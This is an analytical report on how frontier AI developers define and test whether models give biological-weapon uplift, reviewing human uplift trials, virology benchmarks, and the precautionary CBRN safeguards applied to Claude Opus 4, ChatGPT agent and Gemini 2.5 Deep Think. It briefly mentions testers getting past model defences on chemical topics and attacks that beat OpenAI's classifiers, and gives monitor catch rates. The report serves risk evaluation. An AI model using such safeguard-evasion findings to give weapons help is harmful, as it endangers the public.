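When Google added medium-resourced actors in version 3.0, it had to qualify its claim that the actors were unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing the model weights. It now wrote that they were unlikely to pose one "at the level of RAND OC3 groups". In RAND's scheme, security level 2 should stop most professional but opportunistic attackers, and level 3 should stop OC3 groups, such as criminal syndicates and insiders. Google therefore still recommended level 2, although it now worried about somewhat stronger actors.

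In version 3.1, Google kept this argument almost word for word but raised the recommendation to level 2+. The new level adds measures against "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors". These may include background checks, a team that monitors insider risk, round-the-clock incident response, and simulations of attacks by advanced hacking groups. The thieves this level guards against look a lot like OC3 groups, which Google's argument treats as more capable than the actors in its threshold.

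The argument and the recommendation are compatible if the argument is only a reason to stop short of level 3. But the same argument had supported plain level 2 seven months earlier, so it cannot explain the increase. Google raised the level for all three of its misuse thresholds at once, and described the purpose in the changelog as protection "against non-state actors and insider threats". It seems to have raised the level because it reconsidered who might steal its models, rather than who might use them to build a weapon.

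The higher security level makes more sense than Google's argument for it. The argument holds only if whoever steals the model also carries out the attack, but a thief could sell or leak the model to someone else. Anthropic had narrowed ASL-3's protection against insiders in May 2025. Eleven months later, Google added protection against insiders, even though it was still worried about the same misusers.

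Google treats an employee who misuses a model differently from one who steals it. It says that its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, already deal with misuse by employees, and that it needs no additional measures for now. This is reasonable if only a few employees could use a model to cause harm.

Google recommends level 2+ to the whole industry and says that its own security may often exceed it. But Google can accept less if it judges its security adequate, for example because that security matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* review therefore overstates Google's position when it says that Google "commits" to level 2+ as a higher standard.

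## Who gains most from AI help, according to the experiments?

No experiment has settled who gains most from AI help. In 2025, AI models helped novices a great deal with written and computer-based biology problems, but did not clearly change how many finished a set of tasks in a real laboratory. In a 2024 trial, experts appeared to gain more than students from the same model, though the difference could have been due to chance. To judge how much AI would help states, researchers have only expert opinion and a few historical programs.

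### 2024: experts and students with GPT-4

In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. Some people in each group had only the internet, and the others also had a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. All of them answered questions about planning a biological attack, and graders marked the answers on a 10-point scale. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant. The trial was too small to show that experts gain more than students, but if they do, it may be because they ask better questions and notice bad answers.

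In RAND's red-team study, published by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in the same month, 36 people with mixed backgrounds wrote attack plans. Plans written with one AI model scored slightly worse than those written using the internet alone, and plans written with another scored slightly better, but neither difference was significant. The models were ordinary public ones that sometimes refused to help, so the results partly reflect their safeguards.

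Participants in both studies produced written answers, using models that soon looked weak. By August 2024, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-4o raised novices' scores on long biology questions from 20–30% to 50–70%, compared with 30–50% for experts with only the internet. Later researchers gave participants more time and several models at once, and two teams had participants work in a laboratory.

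### Beating virologists at their own specialty

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio built from problems virologists had faced in their own work. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, each of the 322 questions describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed every question, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

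SecureBio set a baseline by giving virologists questions from the areas they considered their strongest, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on matched questions. The scores are low partly because an answer is counted as correct only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With four statements, a random guess is right about one time in sixteen.

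The test's answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concluded that models are surprisingly good at finding that consensus, while individual experts often miss it. The experts took the test alone, but members of a well-funded team or a state program can correct one another. A model that outscores individual virologists may therefore help these threat actors much less than it would help a virologist working alone.

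SecureBio reports on a public dashboard that frontier models have passed the human-expert baselines on its tests and are still improving.

### Three trials of novices

A model's good score on a test does not show that a novice can use its knowledge. Three research teams have tested whether novices can do so by giving them AI models.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and the company Scale AI of novices working at a computer.

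| | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 employees with no laboratory experience | 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates | 57 biology novices, of whom 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program |
| Comparison | OpenAI's o1 plus the internet, or the internet alone | Several mid-2025 models plus the internet, or the internet alone | Several mid-2025 models, or the internet alone |
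| Task | A three-day procedure with bacteria | Eight weeks of tasks that model steps in building a virus | Eight sets of problems, some allowing up to 13 hours |
| Result with AI | 3 of 5 finished on the first attempt | 5.2% finished the three core tasks | About 17% accuracy |
| Result without AI | 1 of 5 | 6.6% | About 5% accuracy |
| Uncertainty | Too few people for a statistical conclusion | The success rate with AI could plausibly be 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it | The odds of a correct answer rose 4.16-fold, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87 |

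The Los Alamos result could easily have arisen by luck. If o1 had made no difference and four of the ten people would have succeeded anyway, at least three of the four would be in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The paper's figures for second attempts are inconsistent, since it reports one extra success in the internet group but a total of three, so only the first-attempt results are of much use.

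Active Site's trial is better evidence, and its participants, about 82% of whom came from STEM fields, resemble the novice in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. The AI group used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The researchers blocked AI tools for the comparison group, which roughly recreates a baseline from before chatbots.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

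Some of the trial's other results suggested that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

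The computer-based study found a much clearer gain, with accuracy rising a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

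AI did not help on one of the eight sets of problems, where participants already had the key scientific paper, so some of the gain on the other sets may have come from finding the right source quickly. Only ten people took most of the written tests, and some participants, unlike a typical science graduate, had experience testing AI models.

### Why did the laboratory results look so different?

The usual explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge. Active Site's trial provides some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text does not.

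But over half of the people without AI managed to keep cells alive, a task the researchers had expected to be hard for this reason. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together very different skills. By their estimate, a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They believe the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, since nobody should publish the routes.

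Some participants failed because they chose the wrong materials or method. In one task, they first had to work out at a computer which of the supplied materials to combine, and how. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as getting this right. Only 12 finished the task, so laboratory skill seemed to be the obstacle. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat logs in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that many people had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and that 31 of the 60 had made their last attempt with a combination or method that could not have worked. Of the other 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

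If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, the models' bad advice explains part of the result, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

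Novices also have trouble using good advice. Someone who does not know the field cannot easily tell a right answer from a wrong one or think of the next question. Two-fifths of Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image to the model. People who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive. AI users came to see the models as less helpful between the second and eighth weeks, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

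The computer-based study shows the same difficulty. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. When AI-assisted novices said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time.

This problem persists with newer models. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asked frontier models to plan complete laboratory experiments. The models handled many individual steps but did not reliably combine them into a working plan. A failed plan usually looked complete and well argued, and its mistakes were visible only to "someone who already knows what the experiment demands." An experienced biologist could correct such a plan, but a novice might spend weeks following it.

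Equipment and time also affect the results, in opposite directions. Active Site gave participants a working laboratory and materials and let them do each task separately, so they avoided much of what a real attacker would have to do. But they worked in four-hour sessions for eight weeks and could not study in between, while a determined person might spend years.

Computer-based tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers had a model write instructions for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. The model did better with the real robot than in simulation, probably because people kept showing it the error messages until the instructions ran, while in simulation it did not always check its own work. Once the instructions ran on the real robot, all three experiments succeeded.

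### Low scores reassure, but high scores are ambiguous

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the research group Epoch AI reviewed what eight AI companies had published about testing their models for biological risk, and found nothing from four of them. Its review, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argued that a model with low scores probably adds little risk, because it lacks even the knowledge an attacker would need, but that a high score is ambiguous, because tests leave out most of the difficulties of real work. Active Site's trial later supported the second point. Participants who could use o3, the model that had beaten 94% of virologists, finished the core tasks no more often than people without it.

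Skeptics would go further and say that high scores mean very little, since attackers also need hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory. Epoch AI accepted that the tests barely covered either, but replied that virologists did not seem to consider hands-on skill much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already had access to a laboratory. It did not think the tests were strong evidence that amateurs could make weapons with AI, but it thought Anthropic was largely right to take precautions because nobody could rule out that possibility.

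Brent and McKelvey find the high scores more alarming. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users toward biological weapons, and they want tests that cover the whole task instead of sampling facts. Active Site's result is evidence against the stronger versions of that view, at least for novices with mid-2025 models.

Epoch AI's argument that a low score is reassuring also has limits. Planned Obsolescence pointed out in October 2024 that a test can show that a model is harmless only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. A low score can also understate how much a model helps people. GPT-4o seemed to score close to zero alone on the same kind of long biology questions where it had roughly doubled novices' scores, although OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading in between. So a low score is reassuring only if the testers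 have tried hard to get the best out of the model, including by pairing it with a person.

This now hardly matters for written tests, because the best models no longer get low scores on most of them. Developers have responded with harder tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments, on the grounds that existing tests may miss how ambiguous such data can be. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how well novices could plan on paper with help from the company's Beam model and with help from Kimi K3, a rival model. The results were not statistically significant, and the comparison does not show how much either model helps beyond the internet alone.

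### What do experts gain?

None of the three novice trials gave AI to experts. The computer-based study shows that novices with AI can outperform unaided experts on some tests, but not how far ahead the experts would be if they had AI too. Any comparison of the two groups' gains since 2024 is therefore indirect.

Trained people may gain more in the laboratory, even if novices improve more on tests, because they can spot the errors that ruin a novice's experiment and already have the hands-on skills. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an AI system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. OpenAI worked with a biosecurity company on several rounds of real experiments in which GPT-5 improved a laboratory protocol. These examples show that a model can contribute to trained people's laboratory work, but they don't measure how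 much better those people did than they would have without it.

AI can also mislead experts. Kevin Esvelt (2025) asked biologists with graduate training to predict the effects of an organism they did not know well. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without, partly because the models made things up, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic's pre-release trials with PhD-level biologists have found gains, but those trials also ended with written plans.

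Trials that give experts only a chatbot could miss their largest gain from AI. Epoch AI notes that language models mainly spread existing abilities to more people, while specialized tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules may do more to make the worst attacks more harmful.

Researchers have practical reasons for starting with novices. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its organizers, whose account was published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. A trial with expert teams would be harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and dangerous subjects need closer supervision. The organizer thinks such trials are feasible and that researchers should start piloting them now.

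### Why state programs are the hardest to study

Researchers can recruit 153 beginners in Boston, but they can't run a trial in which one secret weapons program uses AI for six months and another doesn't. Retired scientists could stand in for the staff, but they would lack the program's private data and equipment, and the staff's years of working together.

The required sample size makes this problem worse. If a model raised an expert team's chance of success from 5% to 10%, a trial would need more than 400 teams with the model and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are not 800 such teams to recruit, and there are even fewer state programs.

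Researchers could measure a program's progress on smaller steps, as Active Site did with its novices, or they could ask experts. Active Site's trial provides a rare check on how accurate expert opinions are. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict its results: 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecasts were that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%.

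The virologists expected AI to add about ten percentage points, close to what the best forecasters expected. Their bigger mistake was to think that nearly a third of beginners could do the work with the internet alone. They misjudged how hard their own profession is for newcomers, which they should have known better than anyone. Opinions about foreign weapons programs deserve at least as much caution, because few experts have seen these programs from the inside and nobody will run a trial to correct mistaken views.

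The forecasters' estimates of overall risk do not help much either, because Parry and colleagues did not ask about each actor separately. After hearing the results, those who answered again lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. These estimates include laboratory accidents as well as attacks by anyone. The forecasters also expected only 7% of AI users to finish if Active Site repeated its trial with 2026 models, which now looks low if the newer models give better advice.

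Historical cases are the other substitute. The Soviet Union ran a large secret program for decades and developed working biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, failed to produce an effective biological weapon in the 1990s, although it killed people with nerve gas. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from such cases that money and documents are not enough, because much of the necessary knowledge is held by teams that have learned to work together. That suggests an AI model might help a new program more than an established one. But the cases are few, the records are incomplete, and none of these programs had a modern AI model.

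### What does this mean for each definition of the actor?

The evidence is most direct for novices with a STEM background, but the conclusion depends more on the kind of help each threshold requires than on who receives it. Anthropic's threshold requires a model to "significantly help" such people, while OpenAI's requires it to enable them to make a weapon. The computer-based study gives some support for significant help from mid-2025 models, at least with planning. Active Site's trial gives little support for the claim that those models enabled people to do something they otherwise could not, though this finding may not still hold for models released more than a year later.

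Google's **low to medium resourced actors** are harder to match to a trial, because none of the trials varied how much money or equipment participants had. Active Site gave its beginners a fully equipped laboratory, which makes them more like wealthy novices than poor ones. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that researchers could limit participants' time, or give them incomplete supplies, to fit the attacker they have in mind. Laboratory robots could make resources matter more, since someone who can buy a robot needs less manual skill.

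AI may give the most help to the **well-funded team without a top specialist** described in Anthropic's current expert threshold. The team's recent PhDs can run a laboratory and check a plan, but they lack the specialized knowledge that models now show on written tests. This is an inference from studies of other people, but researchers could test it safely by giving such teams a hard, harmless problem and adding either a model or a human specialist.

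Most of the new tests relevant to **the expert with a novel weapon**, the actor in OpenAI's Critical threshold, measure the model alone. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes how OpenAI tested whether GPT-6.2 can predict which hypotheses unpublished experiments will support, and whether it can invent new computational methods. These abilities would be useful to an expert, but the tests do not measure how much faster or more successful an expert would become.

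No experiment supports or undermines the choice to focus on **state programs**. A company can still have good reasons to worry about them, such as the damage they could do, but it cannot claim to have measured how much its model helps them. Better measurements might also matter less for states than for novices. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a policy analysis concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter a state.

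## Which models triggered safeguards because they might help novices?

Between May 22 and August 1, 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released its first model with the safeguards for its lower CBRN threshold. All three applied the safeguards as a precaution. No company had shown that its model met the threshold, but each said it was not confident enough to rule that out.

| Model | Release | Framework in force | Finding |
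|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 17, 2025 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" of High but treated the model as High |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 1, 2025 | FSF 2.0 | The model reached an alert threshold, and Google could not rule out the CCL |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic decided to protect its next top model under ASL-3 before it knew whether the model needed that level of protection. It had judged its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the novice threshold, but expected later models to come close. Anthropic wanted the protections to be ready early and its staff to start improving them.

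According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy also requires the company to apply the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Most of Anthropic's tests are therefore "rule-out" tests, which aim to show that a model is below a threshold.

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the internet group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4. Every participant still made at least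 one critical error.

Anthropic had decided in advance that the risk would be acceptable if people with the model scored no more than 2.8 times as high as people without it, and significantly higher if they scored at least 5 times as high. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, which was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

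That was a sensible reading of such a small trial. The internet group averaged 25%, plus or minus 13 percentage points, and an average of 22% would have put Opus 4 over the threshold.

The upper limit was badly chosen. The commentary *Claude 4 You* points out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%, an impossible score. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, is also impossible to meet if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. The commentary quotes a reply, evidently from Anthropic, saying that the company measures uplift in several ways and knows that this metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Because the control group did so well, the trial could raise doubts about a model but could never have shown that it exceeded the upper limit.

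The other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Concern if the model matches or beats experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Laboratory-related questions | Concern if the model matches people on all four parts | Three of four | Close to people's level |

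On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the level that was supposed to show it had reached the threshold. But that score was its best in five attempts, and a novice might not know which of five answers to trust. Anthropic preferred the average score on a different biology test for this reason. On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

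Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both virology tasks, which put it in the range where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic still ruled out the novice threshold, citing the model's smaller gain in the trial and the experts' view that it was clearly weaker than Opus 4. These are good reasons, but weighing them took judgment, and a reader could not have predicted the decision from the published criteria.

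Anthropic's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' questions and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also added slower checks of past conversations, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted researchers. It listed more than 100 security controls.

At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covers all CBRN weapons. *Claude 4 You* describes outside testers who got past the model's defenses on chemical topics, which the strongest protections did not yet cover. Anthropic justified the narrower coverage by saying that biology accounts for the vast majority of the risk. It did not run its own chemical tests and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI safety institutes.

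### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI gave a month's notice on June 18, 2025, when *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described how the company was adding safeguards as its models improved. Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* that OpenAI expected upcoming models to reach High, and quoted its concern about both "people with minimal expertise" and "highly skilled actors". According to the technology site BGR, OpenAI still placed o3, one of its most advanced models at the time, below High.

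In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI representative said that the company needed "near perfection", with human reviewers quick enough to stop whatever the automated systems missed.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* confirms that the first model with High status in biology was ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. Its test scores alone do not explain that status. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than earlier models, all of which beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median scientist with a doctorate, who scored 42%. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that it performed much like o3 overall.

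SecureBio provided the strongest evidence of a difference between ChatGPT agent and o3. It found that ChatGPT agent was roughly as good as o3 on most tasks but better when a task required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions that depend on thorough literature searches, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Two of SecureBio's virologists also noticed that ChatGPT agent could handle several parts of a complex request at once.

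OpenAI based its decision on the accumulation of such gains. It wrote that its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High and that a series of minor improvements could together move a model past that threshold. This is a good argument for acting before any one test gives a dramatic result. But because the rise was gradual, OpenAI had to choose where to draw the line, and it could have drawn it at o3 three months earlier on fairly similar evidence.

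OpenAI's experts were more worried about people with some experience than about true beginners. The seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that rarely refused. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgment. An undergraduate would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could set back even "semi-experienced actors" by months. The experts saw the main danger in a resourceful, persistent novice.

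OpenAI did run a test with novices, but it kept ChatGPT agent's safeguards on. Contractors with backgrounds in STEM fields other than biology took two one-hour quizzes. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both, and ChatGPT agent for only one.

| Average quiz score | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Topic 2 | 37.8% | 36.9% |

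OpenAI designed this test to detect a large effect, defined as a gap of 0.6 standard deviations between the groups. It tested whether the effect was larger than that and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Values so close to 1 are fairly good evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6, though it might not have been zero. OpenAI properly used the result to check the safeguards. It is weak evidence about whether the underlying model met the High threshold, because the safeguards may have blocked the most useful answers.

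In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* credited only Anthropic, among seven developers, with a trial of how much its model helped people plan a biological attack. The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests explains this. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had expert opinions about novices and novices' scores on a protected product, but no trial of novices using an unprotected model. The institute evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4.

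The safeguards monitor every conversation in two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model checks whether an answer is too dangerous to show. On deliberately difficult examples, the slower monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse, banned users who sought weapons information, and planned a less restricted version for vetted scientists.

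These numbers are far from "near perfection", but an attacker has to get past several layers repeatedly, over what OpenAI expects to be weeks or months. The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many requests on early versions, and OpenAI patched all of them before launch.

OpenAI designed the safeguards for a wider group than its threshold covers. Its threat model includes novices who want a known biological weapon and experts who want help making or modifying one. OpenAI had dropped expert help with known weapons from its thresholds three months earlier, but the specialists it consulted evidently still thought the risk worth guarding against, so expert users still faced restrictions.

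### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google adds a step by setting an alert threshold below a CCL, so that it notices a model getting close before the next round of tests. A model that reaches the alert threshold may still lack the dangerous ability. Google then examines the model more closely and decides on a response. If the model turns out to be far from the CCL, the response can be to move the alert threshold. If the examination is inconclusive, Google labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly.

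Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that works on several possible solutions at once, was the first to reach the alert threshold for CBRN. The relevant CCL covered significant help to "a low-resourced actor" who wants to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) attributes the result mainly to an assessment by 15 experts, 8 from inside Google and 7 from outside. They worked through what such an actor would need at each stage of an attack and estimated how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save.

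Google did not publish their estimates. It said only that they expected "substantial uplift" in some parts of the process compared with web searches, and that they disagreed about the chance of success without the model. The model beat its predecessors on all the multiple-choice tests that Google showed. Its answers to open questions were often more detailed but did not reliably get a user through every difficult step. Outside testers reported in interim results that the model occasionally made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

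Google said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL, and released the model with safeguards in the meantime. These included blocking dangerous answers, limiting how much people could use the model, checking conversations afterward, and disabling abusive accounts. Google's internal governance body also reviewed a safety case before launch. Google did not have to change the security of the weights, because it already met the level it recommended for the CCL.

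In November 2025, Google announced that later analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met", but it did not describe that analysis. Google kept safeguards on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, although the model did not reach even the alert threshold under version 3.0 of the framework.

### The newest models

OpenAI has kept treating its leading models as High. The *GPT-5* system card repeats, almost word for word, that the company had no definitive evidence but was taking precautions. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card treats both that life-sciences model and the general-purpose GPT-5.5 as High. The later GPT-6 models are stronger still, so OpenAI probably treats them as High or above. Anthropic has retired the CBRN-3 label but still runs special biology safeguards on its newer models, including Claude Fable 5. Google found that no Gemini model up to and including Gemini 3 Pro had reached the CCL.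 That finding does not cover the TCL, which Google added five months later, or Gemini 4 Argon, which Google assessed against both levels in October 2026.

### Would the earlier wording have given the same result?

No company has published a comparison of this kind, so the answers below are the author's inferences. The author assumed that the companies had the same evidence and were equally cautious, and that only the wording of their thresholds differed.

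| Model | Earlier wording | Same result? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | RSP 1.0: a substantial increase in the risk of a deliberate catastrophe | Probably |
| ChatGPT agent | Preparedness Framework beta, High: help for people with basic training | Probably, but with a different test for release |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | FSF 1.0: help for "a non-expert" with known biological threats | Uncertain |

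The wording of **Anthropic's** novice threshold had hardly changed since October 2024, so the last meaningfully different definition is the one from 2023, which concerned total risk. If Anthropic could not rule out significant help for everyone with a STEM degree, it would have struggled to rule out a substantial increase in total risk. The baseline would also have been similar.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, and not to Sonnet 3.7, because Opus 4 was more capable. It judged both models against the same novice threshold. In the planning trial, participants using Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.53 times as high as the internet group, after Deloitte updated the grading, and those using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high. The narrower security standard of May 2025 changed only what Anthropic had to do once ASL-3 was triggered.

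**OpenAI's** beta framework described almost the same novice as version 2, so ChatGPT agent would have raised the same concern under it. But if the baseline of "existing resources" had included o3, which was already public, the extra help from ChatGPT agent might have looked too small to count. The beta's other route to High, helping an expert develop a novel weapon, would probably not have applied, because specialists from the firm Signature Science tested for this and found no significant help beyond existing resources.

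Under the beta, OpenAI would have had less room for judgment in deciding whether to release ChatGPT agent than it had under Version 2. The beta required a released model to score Medium or below with its safeguards, so OpenAI would have had to argue that the protected version no longer gave people with basic training enough help to make a weapon. The quizzes run with safeguards on would have been relevant evidence.

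It is unclear whether Google's model would also have triggered an alert under the 2024 wording. The experts considered a low-resourced actor, but Google did not say how much scientific training they assumed. If they assumed none, the model probably would have triggered one. But if the useful answers contained errors that only a specialist could spot, the model may have helped a biologist with few resources much more than an amateur. Google also did not say which scenarios led to the alert, and the 2024 thresholds covered only biological ones.

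Gemini 3 Pro's lower result under version 3.0 is hard to attribute to the new wording alone, because Google changed its tests at the same time. Weaker knowledge probably doesn't explain the result, since the model did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of laboratory-related questions and about the same on SecureBio's virology test. Google described the new framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", but Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices, which it had not cited for Deep Think.

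### Does "cannot rule out" make the definition of a novice matter less?

Near the threshold, a company that acts on reasonable doubt can avoid much of the argument about who counts as a novice and how many must succeed, which a company that has to prove a novice can succeed would need to settle. Anthropic's system card called the trial's participants novices but did not give their qualifications, so nobody could use the trial to distinguish the model's effect on people with a STEM degree from its effect on people with one introductory biology course. The result was so close to the limit that the safeguards would have been reasonable for either group.

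The definition of the actor still affects what a company has to rule out. Precaution makes small differences between kinds of novice matter less, but a large change in the actor can still change the outcome. If a threshold covered only people with no scientific education, Anthropic could have given more weight to the fact that every participant in its trial made a critical error, and might have been able to rule out that its model had crossed the threshold. If the threshold covered graduate students with laboratory experience, the opinions of OpenAI's seven experts would have come close to a finding that its model had crossed it.

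Precaution also moves some of the discretion from the wording of the threshold to the standard of proof, because each company decides how much doubt is enough to trigger safeguards. "Cannot rule out" has no natural limit, since nobody can completely exclude the possibility that some novice would succeed with help from a fairly weak model. Anthropic had enough doubt to apply safeguards to Opus 4, which was on the acceptable side of the line in its trial, but not to Sonnet 4, which had scored above the rule-out line on two other tests. A company under pressure to avoid safeguards could change its standard of proof without changing a word of its published threshold.

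The companies give different reasons for the standard. Anthropic valued the chance to practice using the protections before they became essential, and later repeated that it "could no longer confidently rule out" help for people with basic STEM backgrounds. OpenAI wanted to avoid missing a danger that grew gradually. Google includes a safety margin because its threat models and tests may be wrong.

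Outside reactions were mostly favorable. The security nonprofit NTI praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. In Epoch AI's review, Ho and Berg largely supported Anthropic's precaution too. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that OpenAI could argue before July 2025 that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, but with ChatGPT agent its argument depended for the first time on the safeguards working.

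Once a company has applied the safeguards, it is more urgent for outsiders to check whether the filters stop people who want a weapon than to settle whether the novice has a degree. The exact definition of a novice becomes important again if the company wants to remove the safeguards. Anthropic reserved the right to do so if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and to conclude that, it would need to say whom the model cannot help.

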